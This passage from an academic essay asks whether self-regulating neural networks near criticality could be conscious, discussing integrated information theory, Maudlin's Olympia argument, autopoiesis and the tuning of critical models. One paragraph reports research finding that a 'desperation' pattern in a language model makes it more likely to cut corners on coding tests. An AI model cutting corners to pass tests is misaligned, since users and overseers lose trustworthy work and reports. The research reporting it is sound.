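Integrated information theory could count the networks as different even before the disturbance, because it is about what a system's parts can do to one another as well as what they are doing. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) classify it as a theory on which consciousness depends on intrinsic causal structure, meaning how a system's present state constrains its own past and future. Two systems can therefore behave alike and differ greatly in Φ. The paper describes a network of four units with a Φ of 391.25, and a computer of 117 units that always produces the same output as the network but has a Φ below 6.

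Applying the theory to homeostatic rules is an inference. Firing changes the connection strengths only in the regulated network, so the two networks have different causal structures and could have different values of Φ even while their spikes are identical.

Whether a hand-set network and a regulated one differ in Φ depends partly on whether the regulator is inside the system being assessed. If the neurons are the system's only parts, the calculation holds the connection strengths constant as background conditions, and the two networks get the same Φ. Including the regulator requires treating the connections as parts with states of their own. In a five-node network like those of Popiel and colleagues, even if each of the ten connections could only be weak or strong, the system would have 15 parts and 32,768 states instead of five parts and 32 states.

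Integrated information theory holds that among overlapping candidate systems, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious, and this rule determines where a conscious system ends. A regulating process in every synapse would be hard to separate from the rest of the network. If a separate computer instead measured the average firing rate and adjusted all the connections through a single control, disconnecting it would leave nearly all the interactions among the neurons intact, so the computer would probably fall outside the conscious system.

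The speed of the rule matters too, because the timescale that counts in the theory is the one at which Φ is highest. If u is 0.0001, one spike weakens a neuron's connections by about 0.01%. Over a few milliseconds, the rule barely changes how the neurons can affect one another. Over a minute, it can change the connections by several percent, but a description in one-minute steps averages away the individual spikes through which the neurons interact. If Φ is highest over milliseconds, a slow regulator adds almost nothing to it.

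If a regulator did increase Φ, it would do so by adding a causal loop, not by keeping the network near criticality. A rule that strengthened a neuron's connections whenever the neuron fired would also add a causal loop, but it would tend to push the network away from criticality. Integrated information theory would therefore support the mechanism claim only if stabilizing loops contributed something to Φ that other loops did not.

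Kanai and Ma (2026) take a more flexible approach in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They compare systems by how each relevant internal intervention would change each relevant internal measurement. Suppose the connection strength W is reduced by 10%. After 100 steps, W is still 0.9 in the hand-set network but has returned to about 1 in the regulated one, so the two can count as different. But Kanai and Ma leave it to theories of consciousness to determine which interventions are relevant, and they mention emotional regulation as something a theory might require. Under a theory that required only the right pattern of spikes, interventions on W could be irrelevant.

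### Machinery that stands idle

These approaches distinguish the networks partly by what would happen if conditions were different. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) presents a strong objection to letting such possibilities determine whether a system is conscious. He argues against the view that running the right program is enough for consciousness. He assumes that what someone experiences at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time. For instance, an object that doesn't interact with a person's brain can't start or stop a toothache.

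Maudlin imagines a clockwork computer called Klara, whose memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Suppose Klara has a toothache when it runs a certain program on a certain starting arrangement of water. Someone who knows which trough Klara will use at each step can put the troughs in that order. A simple arm can then move along the row, filling and emptying the troughs just as Klara would have. The arm computes nothing, because it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained.

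Maudlin then adds many copies of Klara, each stopped at a different step by a block of wood between its gears. A chain connects each block to a float in one of the troughs. If a trough contains the wrong amount of water when the arm arrives, the float moves and pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over. The whole machine, which Maudlin calls Olympia, now responds correctly to any arrangement of water, so it is running the program. But if the water starts in the original arrangement, no float moves, and all the copies of Klara stand still while the arm travels along the row.

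If having a toothache depends on running the program, Olympia has one when the copies are connected and doesn't when they are disconnected, although the physical activity is the same in both cases. Maudlin also imagines the chains slowly rusting until they are too weak to pull out the blocks. At that point the toothache has to stop, even though nothing has pulled on the chains.

He applies the same reasoning to brains. Suppose two recordings of a person's brain show exactly the same neurons firing in the same pattern, but after the first recording someone cut a connection that had played no part in the activity. It is hard to believe that the cut could have made the person unconscious during the second recording.

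In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) uses Chalmers's gradual-replacement argument against functionalism. He imagines a robot looking at a red square, with a program that contains branches for other things it might have seen. Bishop deletes the unused branches one at a time, until the robot can only do what it is already doing. If those branches mattered to the robot's experience of red, deleting code that wasn't running would have to make that experience fade or vanish.

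Chalmers objects that the final robot no longer responds to its input. Bishop replies that a fault in the original robot's visual system could leave it stuck on an image of a red square. The robot would be just as unresponsive, but its program would read the same numbers as before, so Bishop thinks its experience would be the same.

Anaesthesia seems to fit this reasoning. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies objections to digital consciousness, cites the philosopher Colin Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have happened, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. It also cites Fekete and Edelman's point that anyone who thinks experience depends on unrealized possibilities must explain how it does.

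Neither Maudlin nor Bishop discusses criticality, but one can apply their reasoning to a regulator that acts only when W leaves the range from 0.98 to 1.02. While W is within that range, nothing in the regulator moves, and disconnecting it would not change the network's activity. It is hard to see how disconnecting it could end the network's experience. A defender of the mechanism claim could require the regulator to be acting, but then the network would become conscious only after drifting away from criticality.

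Some replies to Maudlin don't support the view that a working regulator is part of the condition. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) describes Klein's objection that Olympia has the results of a computation in advance, so it may not perform the kind of computation on which consciousness depends. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. Either reply might save computational theories of consciousness, but neither explains what an idle regulator contributes. The neurons in a critical network aren't replaying stored results, and they behave the same way whether or not the idle regulator is connected.

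### A regulator that is never idle

A more promising reply is that a homeostatic rule is always active. Even at the fixed point, the average connection strength, W, stays the same only because gains and losses cancel. In practice W hovers around that point, so they rarely cancel exactly. Switching off the rule therefore stops a physical process, unlike disconnecting the motionless copies of Klara.

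Maudlin's objection therefore doesn't apply directly, since it is about machinery that has no effect on what happens. He allows that running a certain kind of program might be necessary for consciousness, provided that the system's physical activity directly supports the program's counterfactuals. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) similarly distinguishes a machine that merely replays the right activity, which doesn't perform any interesting computation, from one that checks at every step whether it has gone off course, which may do enough to be conscious. A rule that responds to every spike is more like the second machine.

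To test this reply, suppose an engineer records every change the rule makes to the connections during one second. The engineer then returns the network to its starting state, repeats the same inputs and chance events, and applies the recorded changes instead of running the rule. The spikes and connection strengths are the same as before, and corrections still happen at every step. But the firing no longer causes the corrections, so the network isn't regulating itself. If constant correction were all that mattered, replaying the recording would meet the condition as well as a working regulator does.

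A defender of the mechanism claim can answer that the two runs differ in what actually happens, not just in what would have happened, because spikes weaken the connections in one run and the recording weakens them in the other. Maudlin accepts that such a difference can matter. He discusses a thought experiment by Arnold Zuboff in which someone cuts the links between a brain's neurons and gives each neuron a cartridge that makes it fire at the right times. Maudlin thinks the pattern of firing alone is not enough, and that the active causal connections between parts of the brain also count.

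This makes the mechanism claim defensible for regulators that are always at work, but it doesn't show that their work contributes to experience, since a person's kidneys are always at work too. The problem is worst for slow regulators, which are never idle but have almost no effect on the spikes from one second to the next.

A fast rule affects the spikes, but someone who thinks that only present dynamics matter can already count it as part of those dynamics. They still disagree with the regulator view about whether it matters that the rule keeps the network near criticality. Settling that would require comparing the rule with a process that affects the spikes just as strongly but doesn't correct W.

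Tucker and colleagues suggest what a regulator might contribute from moment to moment. If feeling anxious involves the brain shifting weight towards sensory evidence, then stopping those shifts would change what the person felt, and regulation would be part of what anxiety is like. It wouldn't follow that someone calmly looking at a red square needs a regulator to see its colour.

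## The view that regulation must keep the system itself alive

The self-regulating network's regulation does not keep the network alive, so according to the stakes claim it has no bearing on consciousness. The idea comes from an attempt in biology to work out what makes something alive.

### A cell produces the parts that produce it

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela asked what all living things have in common. They distrusted lists of properties such as reproduction, because whenever someone built a system with the listed properties, a sceptic could add another. Their answer was autopoiesis, or self-production. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), they define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces its own components, which in turn keep regenerating the network and make it a distinct unit in space.

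A bacterium is such a system. Its enzymes build fatty molecules, which form a membrane around the cell. The membrane holds the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together for the reactions to continue. If the membrane bursts, the cell's contents drift apart and the reactions stop, so nothing makes a new membrane. Even an undamaged cell has to keep replacing its parts, because they wear out. If the membrane lost 1% of its remaining molecules every minute and production stopped, half of it would be gone after 69 minutes.

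A car's moving parts also affect one another, but driving the car doesn't produce its pistons. They are made in a factory, and they still exist when the engine is off.

Maturana and Varela hold that any physical system with an autopoietic organization is alive, whatever it is made of, and they see no reason why people couldn't design one. So the claim that regulation must keep the system itself alive doesn't depend on any claim about how the system originated. If chemists assembled a working cell from bottled ingredients, it would be autopoietic as soon as it began to produce its own parts. Davidson's Swampman, a body created by lightning, would also qualify because it would have to breathe and eat to stay alive.

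### How anything can matter to a cell

A cell may produce itself without having interests. Maturana and Varela thought purposes exist only in an observer's description of a machine, and they called living systems "purposeless".

Varela later took a different view, arguing with Weber in *Life after Kant* (2002) that organisms are the source of their own purposes. They build on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who pointed out that an organism remains the same individual only by constantly exchanging its matter. Unlike a stone, which can last for a million years without doing anything, an organism must stay active or die. This condition is called precariousness, and Weber and Varela think it gives every organism the basic purpose of keeping itself going.

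That purpose gives meaning to the organism's surroundings. Sucrose, for example, is only a molecule in itself. It becomes food because a bacterium needs it to stay alive, and so swims towards it and uses it.

*Living systems* objects that the interactions between an organism and its environment don't justify this talk of purposes. A biochemist could describe everything that happens when a bacterium reaches the sucrose without mentioning what the bacterium needs. Weber and Varela agree that one can describe a cell entirely from the outside, as most biochemists do, but they reply that a system that produces itself also establishes a point of view from which some things are good and others bad. Their critics doubt this, and the biochemical facts would be the same either way.

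In *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who shares much of Varela's outlook, identified a gap in the argument. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a system either is producing itself or has fallen apart. This distinguishes survival from death, but it doesn't make one way of being alive better than another.

Suppose two cells both disintegrate if their internal sugar falls below 1 unit. Both have 5 units and are losing 0.1 per minute, so they have 40 minutes left. One carries on as before until it disintegrates. The other detects the decline and swims to where there is more sugar. After ten minutes both cells are still intact and fully autopoietic, but only the second is treating its situation as bad. Di Paolo calls this ability adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and it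 acts to move away from them. He argues that nothing can be better or worse for a system that lacks adaptivity.

Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, illustrate a similar difference with examples from the philosopher Mark Bickhard. A candle flame is precarious and keeps its own combustion going, but it can't change what it does when conditions get worse, whereas a bacterium can change direction when the food concentration drops. So precariousness alone doesn't give a system the kind of stake Di Paolo has in mind.

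Another way to define self-maintenance precisely is by which parts of a system keep which others in existence. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) distinguish processes, such as a reaction that breaks down sugar, from constraints, which act on a process but stay the same while it takes place. An enzyme, for instance, speeds up a reaction without being altered by it, although it eventually wears out. A system has closure when its constraints depend on one another for their existence, as the enzymes and the membrane do in a cell. Such a system still needs matter and energy from outside.

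Mossio and the philosopher Alvaro Moreno have built a theory of biological autonomy around closure. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2017), Mossio and Bich use closure to explain how organisms can have purposes without a designer. On this account, a membrane is there for the sake of the cell because it helps maintain the cell, which in turn maintains the membrane. Mossio and Bich think closure is highly unlikely outside biology, though critics say many simple, non-living systems would meet the definition.

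Mossio and Bich also regard it as controversial whether self-organizing physical systems have even a simpler form of self-determination. One might doubt that Bak's sandpile does, because although the avalanches maintain the slope and the slope shapes the avalanches, the pile does not produce its own sand.

### Thermostats, networks and cells

Homeostasis keeps a variable within bounds, whereas autopoiesis keeps the regulating system itself in existence. Maturana and Varela describe autopoietic systems as an unusual kind of homeostatic system, one that keeps its own organization constant.

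In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos (2012) draw a similar contrast with the work of Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics. Ashby described regulation as a change in the states of fixed components, but in a cell the components themselves come and go. Bich and Arnellos conclude that autopoiesis is possible only with parts that are unstable and transform one another as molecules do. This is stricter than Maturana and Varela's position that the material doesn't matter.

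A thermostat is a clear case of homeostasis without autopoiesis. It turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough. If it breaks, the room gets cold but the thermostat stays on the wall. Even when it works, it does not repair its own wiring.

Homeostatic plasticity differs from a cell's production of membrane, although it may make a network look more like a cell by regulating something inside it. The network's connections gain strength at the same steady rate even when every neuron is silent. A cell makes new membrane through reactions that depend on its existing membrane, so the supply depends on the cell's state.

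In terms of closure of constraints, the network only partly resembles a living system. With a slow rule, W hardly changes during the few milliseconds in which a spike triggers others, so it acts as a constraint on the spiking. Over minutes, the spiking helps bring W back towards its critical value, so the activity and the constraint affect each other. But the neurons, the wiring, the power supply and the rule itself are also constraints, and the spiking does not help maintain them. A living brain's activity, by contrast, drives the breathing that supplies its cells with oxygen, which they use to rebuild their own parts.

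An engineer could make the network's existence depend on its regulation by adding a device that burns out the hardware if fewer than 0.1% of the neurons fire for an hour. A network without a working regulator might then fall silent and burn out, while the self-regulating network would survive. The self-regulating network would meet the condition in the stakes claim as the first section stated it, but it is hard to believe that adding the device could give the network experiences.

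A defender of the stakes claim has a good reason to exclude this case. The danger comes from an attached device, and removing it would leave the network safer and otherwise unchanged. Removing a cell's need to produce itself would not make the cell safer, because no cell would be left. Maudlin's objection to idle machinery also applies to the device, which does nothing as long as the network fires normally, whereas a cell is always decaying and repairing itself.

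The stakes claim therefore requires more than a system that depends on regulation: the regulation must be part of the activity by which the system keeps producing itself. A network that only holds itself near criticality does not meet this condition, however reliable its rule is and whether or not anyone tuned it.

### From being alive to having experiences

Even a system that meets the condition might feel nothing. Weber and Varela go furthest in connecting life with experience, attributing a subjective perspective to even the simplest organisms because a bacterium evaluates everything it encounters by the effect on its own survival. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the view, since it seems to imply that every gut bacterium is a subject.

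In his preface to Maturana and Varela's book, the cyberneticist Stafford Beer argues that firms, hospitals and countries are autopoietic and therefore alive. Maturana and Varela didn't settle whether societies are biological systems. If Beer were right and autopoiesis were sufficient for experience, a hospital would have experiences in addition to those of its patients and staff.

The philosopher Evan Thompson, who worked with Varela, is more cautious. In *Mind in Life* (2007), he argued that life and mind are continuous, with the organization that defines living things reappearing in richer forms in minds. But in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), he distinguishes responding to what is good or bad for oneself from feeling it as pleasant or unpleasant. He thinks one can make a plausible case that all organisms feel, but that their responses alone don't establish it. He also finds the case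 for limiting feeling to animals inconclusive.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the idea that only living systems can be conscious, but not necessarily all of them. His view therefore doesn't commit him to saying that bacteria are conscious. He allows that life need not be based on carbon, and he doesn't claim that a conscious artefact is impossible.

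This answers the objection about bacteria, but if being alive isn't enough, conscious organisms must have something that bacteria lack, such as a certain kind of nervous system. Someone who thinks that only present dynamics matter can then ask why that feature wouldn't be enough by itself, so Seth needs to explain what being alive contributes.

Seth's answer is about interoception, the brain's perception of the inside of the body. The brain has to infer the body's condition from incomplete signals, just as it infers what is in front of the eyes. On a hot day, for instance, it may infer that the body is short of water, and the person feels thirsty, which is unpleasant and makes them want to drink. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, describe his view as holding that such inferences about the body are a fundamental form of consciousness. These inferences feel good or bad because they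 are about whether the body is staying within the limits it can survive.

Seth's account is narrower than the claim that all life feels, because it requires a brain that predicts the state of the body, which a bacterium lacks. It also makes regulation part of what a feeling is, as Tucker and colleagues do with anxiety. But for Seth the important variables are the conditions of a living body, and the branching ratio of the brain's activity isn't obviously one of them.

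### Six signs of an organism

Chandaria and colleagues, many of whom work at Google DeepMind, place views like Seth's at what they call the organismic level, the fourth of five levels of description that run from outward behaviour to the interaction between an organism and its environment. They propose six indicators that would make a machine a better candidate for consciousness if this level were the right one, but they don't argue that it is. The indicators are demanding, and a system need not meet all of them to be conscious. The last column below applies them to the self-regulating network.

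| Indicator | What it requires | Self-regulating network |
|---|---|---|
| Existential precariousness | The system must work to continue existing, and its processing serves that end | No. Its parts last without any activity |
| Homeostatic or allostatic regulation | It keeps its internal conditions within viable limits, and this is integrated with its information processing | Partly. It regulates its firing, but its existence doesn't depend on the result |
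| Interoceptive inference | It predicts its own internal state | No. The rule reacts to spikes without predicting them |
| Valenced affect | Its inferences about itself have a felt quality of better or worse | Nothing in the rule suggests this |
| Embodied agency | Those inferences drive it to act in the world to stay viable | No |
| Physical state-sensing | Its parts change physically with its overall condition, which affects later processing | Partly, in suitable hardware. Each synapse responds to only one neuron |

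The indicator for valenced affect is hard to apply, because nobody can check whether a system's states have a felt quality without already knowing that it is conscious. Chandaria and colleagues suggest an easier test of whether the system tracks what is better or worse for its own operation and is motivated by this.

Their requirement for precariousness is the most important one for self-regulating machines. Self-maintenance would have to be "an intrinsic feature of the system's organisation rather than a programmed goal". A robot's instruction to recharge its battery is a programmed goal. A programmer could delete the instruction and the robot would still be there, at least until its battery ran down, whereas a cell can't work without producing itself.

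Self-organized criticality is a less obvious case because nobody gave the network the goal of being critical. Its criticality is in this sense an intrinsic result of its organization. But this isn't enough to meet the requirement, because the organization maintains a level of firing rather than the network itself.

Chandaria and colleagues discuss a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as an example of a system that has something resembling feeling but nothing at stake. Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts and affect its behavior. A pattern for desperation, for example, makes the model more likely to cut corners. Distress pushes an animal to act in a similar way, but failing a coding test doesn't threaten the model's existence, so on the organismic view the failure doesn't matter to the model. Someone who thinks the right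 computation is enough for feeling might still count the pattern as evidence of it.

### Whether evolution could have taken another path

All the creatures that people confidently regard as conscious are alive. But they also evolved, contain carbon and have nervous systems, and nobody thinks every feature they share is necessary for consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues raise the possibility that self-maintenance is just part of how consciousness happened to evolve. Natural selection could only have produced conscious creatures that kept themselves alive, even if consciousness doesn't require self-maintenance.

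A defender of the organismic view might reply that experience involves caring about things, and that nothing can matter to a system that has nothing at stake. The defender would add that if nothing matters to a system, there is nothing it is like to be that system.

The reply is most convincing for experiences such as pain and fear, since it is hard to make sense of a terrible pain that doesn't matter at all to the one who has it. The reply is less convincing for calmly seeing a red square. A defender might say that even this experience has a background of bodily feeling, such as being comfortable or slightly tired. That may be true of people, but it doesn't show that a system without such a background would see nothing, which is the point in dispute.

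What people experience as mattering is also only loosely connected to survival. A person can care more about a friend, or about a mathematical problem, than about staying alive. Defenders can say that these concerns grew out of simpler ones about the body. But this explains where caring came from, and the objection was that we may learn little from a capacity's origin about what it now requires.

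### People whom machines keep alive

Patients on life support provide a practical test of this view, because machines do some of the regulating that keeps them alive. Some people whose breathing muscles have failed live for years on ventilators while fully awake. Other machines can add oxygen to the blood of awake patients whose lungs have failed. Nobody doubts that these patients are conscious.

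A defender of the stakes claim can answer that a ventilator replaces only one part of a person's self-maintenance. The patient's cells still produce their own components, and the brain still regulates other parts of the body. Closure of constraints doesn't require independence from the outside world, and healthy people also depend on oxygen they don't make.

This is a reasonable answer to the ordinary cases, but we can imagine a more extreme one. Suppose machines took over regulating a person's breathing, heartbeat, temperature and blood sugar so well that the brain never had to correct anything, while signals from the body still reached the brain as before. The person would probably go on seeing, thinking and remembering, even if some bodily feelings faded. If so, a person can have experiences without their brain keeping the body alive at every moment.

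The defender could reply that the neurons would still be maintaining themselves. However, neurons also do this during deep anaesthesia, and skin cells do it all the time. Self-maintenance by cells might be a background condition for consciousness, but it can't explain why a person has experiences at one time and not at another.

The theory also has trouble moving from cells to whole animals. Weber and Varela say that a multicellular organism isn't autopoietic in the way a cell is, because it doesn't construct itself on the same principles. They think it inherits autonomy through the organization of its nervous system. This makes it less clear whether the stake that matters for human experience belongs to the cells, the nervous system or the whole body, and the patients on machines show that the three can be separated.

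### Combining criticality with survival

Someone who accepts the stakes claim might still give criticality a role. A person has as much at stake in deep sleep as when awake, so something else has to explain why consciousness fades. Perhaps being alive determines which systems can be conscious, and their distance from criticality determines when they are.

On this combined view, a network tuned by hand and one that regulates itself would both fail to meet the condition for consciousness, because neither is alive. A living brain that an engineer had tuned to criticality would meet it, as long as its body still maintained itself. So the combined view gives self-organized criticality no special role unless the brain's regulation of its own activity is part of how the animal stays alive.

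Staying near criticality is only loosely connected to staying alive. Sooter and colleagues found that the brain moves away from criticality in non-REM sleep, and this shift is a normal part of an animal's life, unlike a dangerous shortage of oxygen. Criticality may help an animal survive by making its brain better at responding to the world, but many other properties of brains do that too.

In *Conceptual Foundations of Physiological Regulation incorporating the Free Energy Principle*, Bettinger and Friston connect criticality more closely to regulation by using a conceptual model of criticality to reinterpret homeostasis itself. They also build on the idea of allostasis, which is regulation that achieves stability through change, often by anticipating what the body will need. For example, the heart may speed up before a race begins. Bettinger and Friston add a return to stability afterwards.

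The network's rule has a fixed target, but a second process could change it. If that process halved u before a demanding task, the level of firing at which the rule is in balance would rise from 1% to 2%, and restoring u afterwards would bring it back to 1%. This would make the network's regulation more like a body's, but the regulation would still not produce the network's parts. A system could fit Bettinger and Friston's account of physiological regulation without having a life to preserve.

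The plasma paper by Hinrichs and colleagues comes closer to a test for whether a system maintains itself. A plasma is a gas in which many atoms have lost electrons, and a dusty plasma also contains tiny solid grains. The grains can arrange themselves into helices, which channel the flow of charged particles that holds them together. If the flow stops, the structure dissolves. Hinrichs and colleagues use these plasmas to ask what physical conditions life and consciousness might require, without claiming that the plasmas are alive or conscious.

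They propose that a candidate must take in usable energy, produce entropy, maintain information through continued activity, and have organizational closure. It must also respond to noise within limits: too much noise destroys its organization, and too little response leaves it rigid. This last condition resembles criticality, though they don't define it by a critical point. Their measure of closure is meant to rule out order that the environment imposes. In simplified notation, it is

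closure = (own / (outside + ε)) × (1 − e^(−shared/ε)).

"Own" is how much information the system's present state gives about its next state, "outside" is how much the state of its surroundings gives, and "shared" is the information the system and its surroundings have in common now. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If own = 2 bits, outside = 0.09, shared = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, closure is about 20. If outside rises to 1.99 because the surroundings are driving the system, closure falls to about 1. A completely isolated system has zero closure because it shares no information with its surroundings.

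The measures don't yet work as intended. Hinrichs and colleagues expected them to distinguish a simulated driven convection pattern, like the rolls that form in a heated liquid, from a simulated chemical pattern that maintains itself. On the closure measure, the share attributed to a pattern's own past was 0.988 for the self-maintaining pattern, barely more than the 0.948 for convection. The measures for information and noise separated the patterns, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The researchers attribute this to describing each pattern with a single number, which captured its activity but not its organization, and they don't claim to have measured closure. Their laboratory plasmas also depend on an external voltage and gas flow, so even the plasmas don't generate all the conditions they need.

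A better version of the measure might still fail to exclude the hand-set network, because it would detect outside control only while that control continues. Once the engineer has fixed the connection strengths and left, the network's present spikes are the best predictor of its next ones, and its surroundings contribute only a few stray inputs. The network could therefore score highly on closure even though a person had tuned it. If the engineer stayed and kept correcting the connection strengths, her adjustments would help predict the network's activity and its score would fall, though only slightly if the corrections were slow.

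## Whether self-regulation removes the need for a tuner

The self-regulating network sets its own W, but someone chose the constants τ and u in its rule. If those constants decide whether the network becomes critical, the engineer may only have replaced one tuned parameter with two. The contrast between tuned and self-organized systems, on which the origin claim depends, would then be weaker than it looks. The same doubt applies even to Bak's sandpile, the standard example of a system that needs no tuning.

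### The tuning hidden in the sandpile

The sandpile has no temperature to adjust, but whoever writes its rules makes two choices that matter just as much. The first is to conserve sand except at the edges of the grid. If 1% of the moving grains vanished instead, each toppling, which moves four grains, would destroy 0.04 of a grain on average. In the long run the pile has to lose as much sand as it gains, so each added grain could cause no more than 25 topplings on average, however large the grid. When the rules conserve sand, that average grows without limit as the grid gets larger.

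The other choice is to add each grain only after the previous avalanche has finished, even if that avalanche took a million topplings. In effect, the sand arrives infinitely slowly compared with the avalanches. If grains landed while squares were still toppling, separate avalanches would merge.

For these reasons, Kinouchi and colleagues say even perfect self-organized criticality is in a sense fine-tuned. In *A devil's advocate view on 'self-organized' brain criticality*, Gros (2021) likewise attributes the sandpile's power laws to conservation and the infinite separation of timescales.

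Nobody has to arrange for real sand to be conserved, because it doesn't vanish. But neurons don't conserve spikes, so a network of them has to compensate by balancing gains and losses, and that balance depends on constants.

### The constants in neural models

Bonachela, de Franciscis and colleagues (2010), in *Self-organization without conservation*, argue that this kind of balance can't produce true criticality without tuning. They say the gains and losses keep carrying the network back and forth across the critical point. The network would stay exactly at that point only if the gains and losses canceled perfectly, which would require fine-tuned constants. They think a system that needs such constants shouldn't be called self-organized.

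Their example is an influential model that Levina, Herrmann and Geisel published in 2007. In the discrete-time version that Kinouchi and colleagues give, each connection follows the rule

W[t+1] = W[t] + (A − W[t])/τ − uW[t]s[t],

where s[t] is 1 if the sending neuron fires at step t and 0 if it doesn't. Each spike removes a fraction u of the connection's strength, which then recovers towards A, the strength of a fully rested connection. A is a further hyperparameter, and its value matters. If the critical strength is 1 and A is 0.9, the network will stay subcritical however long it rests.

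The rule makes criticality easier to reach. Zeraati and colleagues explain that a large avalanche uses up so much transmitter that it temporarily disconnects the neurons and prevents another large avalanche, while a run of small ones lets the connections recover. Levina, Herrmann and Geisel calculated that any A above 1 would make an infinitely large network critical.

However, when Bonachela and colleagues simulated 1,000 neurons, they found that the network's behavior depended on the parameter A. The network was subcritical at A = 0.9, critical at about 1.4, and supercritical at 1.9, where very large avalanches were too common for a power law. Kinouchi and colleagues, citing the original work, report that the network is quasicritical when A is between 1.7 and 2.3, which includes the 1.9 that Bonachela and colleagues call supercritical. They disagree about which values of A are acceptable,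 but in practice A does need some tuning.

Bonachela and colleagues argue that the original calculation wrongly assumed the network's connection strength stays at its average. Instead, the connections recover until the network is supercritical, a large avalanche drains them, and the cycle repeats. A network that spends half its time subcritical at σ = 0.8 and half supercritical at σ = 1.2 has an average σ of 1, the critical value.

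These swings didn't shrink in larger networks. Kinouchi and colleagues add that the swings do shrink if τu stays finite as the network grows, but W then settles slightly above the critical value. Either way, the network is only quasicritical.

Other models are sensitive to different constants. Kinouchi and colleagues describe a model by Hsu and Beggs in which one rule adjusts the neurons' spontaneous activity and another adjusts their connections. The branching ratio reached 1 when the first rule's rate constant was about half the second's.

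### Who turns the dial

Victor Hernandez-Urbina and Michael Herrmann built a model in which a neuron's outgoing connections grow more when few of its targets respond to its spikes, and shrink more when it fires again soon after its last spike. This rule brought the networks to criticality from random starting connection strengths, but it required four constants. In a passage that Kinouchi and colleagues quote at length, Hernandez-Urbina and Herrmann ask whether they had simply moved the tuning from the connection strengths to these constants.

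They answer that a control parameter is like a dial, and that a system self-organizes if only the system itself turns the dial. They admit that they had to configure the neurons to make this happen, since "nothing comes out of nothing", but they did not turn the dial. The connection strengths changed because of what individual neurons did, and no neuron had information about whether the whole network was critical.

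Kinouchi and colleagues agree, and compare such rules to the regulation of body temperature. That regulation presumably has hyperparameters too, but people still say the body regulates its own temperature.

Gros has a stricter standard. He thinks self-organization should produce something that isn't already in the rules, so explicitly regulating a system towards a critical point doesn't qualify. Kinouchi and colleagues' review includes a clear example, a rule that strengthens a neuron's connections if its local branching ratio is below 1 and weakens them if it is above 1. The designer has put the critical value, 1, into the rule. The simple rule from the two-network example does better by Gros's standard, because it contains neither σ nor Wc.

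This is a reasonable way to classify models, but it is hard to see why the distinction should matter for experience. Both kinds of rule could hold a network at the same W by letting the network's activity change its connections.

### How much tuning is left

Hernandez-Urbina and Herrmann's answer settles what to call these systems. It doesn't say how carefully someone has to choose the constants. For the simple rule, one can work this out. If C = 1 and β = 1, as before, the network settles at

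W = Wc × (1 + 1/(τu)).

With τ = 1000, Wc = 1 and u = 0.1, W is 1.01, or 1% above critical. Doubling u to 0.2 moves W to 1.005, or 0.5% above critical. If an engineer doubled W in the hand-set network, W would rise from 1.01 to 2.02, far outside the critical region.

The hand-set network is also more sensitive to small errors. A 1% error in a hand-set W changes W by 1%, but a 1% error in u changes W by only about 0.01%, because u affects only the small term 1/(τu). To get within 2% of critical, the engineer of the hand-set network has to choose a W between 0.98 and 1.02, while the engineer of the self-regulating network can choose any u from 0.05 to 0.5, a tenfold range.

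The engineer of the hand-set network also has to know Wc. If something raised Wc from 1 to 1.2, the hand-set W of 1.01 would be about 16% too low, and somebody would have to notice and correct it. In the self-regulating network, W would pass 1.2 after about 200 steps without anyone changing u or τ.

The engineer must still choose τ and u with some care. With τ = 20 and u = 0.1, gains and losses balance only when half the neurons are firing. In the earlier example, where a neuron cannot fire twice in a row, this happens at W = 2, twice the critical value. The rule therefore replaces a precise choice with a rough one, which Kinouchi and colleagues call coarse tuning. They find in many models that criticality depends less on the hyperparameters than on the original control parameter.

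A further rule could choose the hyperparameters. In a model by Peng and Beggs, the hyperparameter u changes after every avalanche according to how many neurons at the edge of the network fired, and reaches a suitable value by itself. Kinouchi and colleagues suggest that each additional such level might reduce how precise the remaining tuning has to be. But someone would still have to write the top rule. In Peng and Beggs's model, that rule also uses information about the whole edge of the network, which no single synapse has.

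### Criticality as a side effect

Gros also questions whether criticality is what brains regulate. He notes that living bodies stay roughly constant even though a typical protein in a cell has a half-life of only about 20 hours. He argues that the brain's activity must be similarly stationary, meaning that its statistics stay about the same over time.

Gros is referring to the brain's activity at rest. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and a demanding task adds only about 5% to the brain's resting consumption. He infers that resting activity probably does something essential, so the brain has to maintain it even though input from the senses and other brain areas keeps changing.

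A strongly subcritical network can't generate much of its own activity, because its activity rises and falls in proportion to its input. At criticality, activity varies only with the square root of the input. In Gros's calculation, when the external input drops from 0.01 to 0.001, the total input neurons receive drops only from about 0.09 to 0.03, because most of it comes from other neurons in the network. Well above criticality, the activity sustains itself but is chaotic. Gros concludes that a brain can generate much of its own activity only if it is close to the critical point.

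On this account, near-criticality is a side effect of keeping the brain active, and any benefits for information processing are incidental. Gros therefore prefers the term "self-regulated" to "self-organized". For example, the simple rule holds firing at 1%, and the network ends up near criticality as a result.

The argument depends on resting activity being essential, which Gros treats as an assumption that needs more study. If he is right, it is misleading to describe the brain as seeking criticality. This wouldn't affect theories such as ConCrit, which hold that being near the critical point matters however a brain got there. But it poses a difficulty for the view that regulating criticality is itself special, because the brain would be regulating something else.

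### A target that is hard to miss

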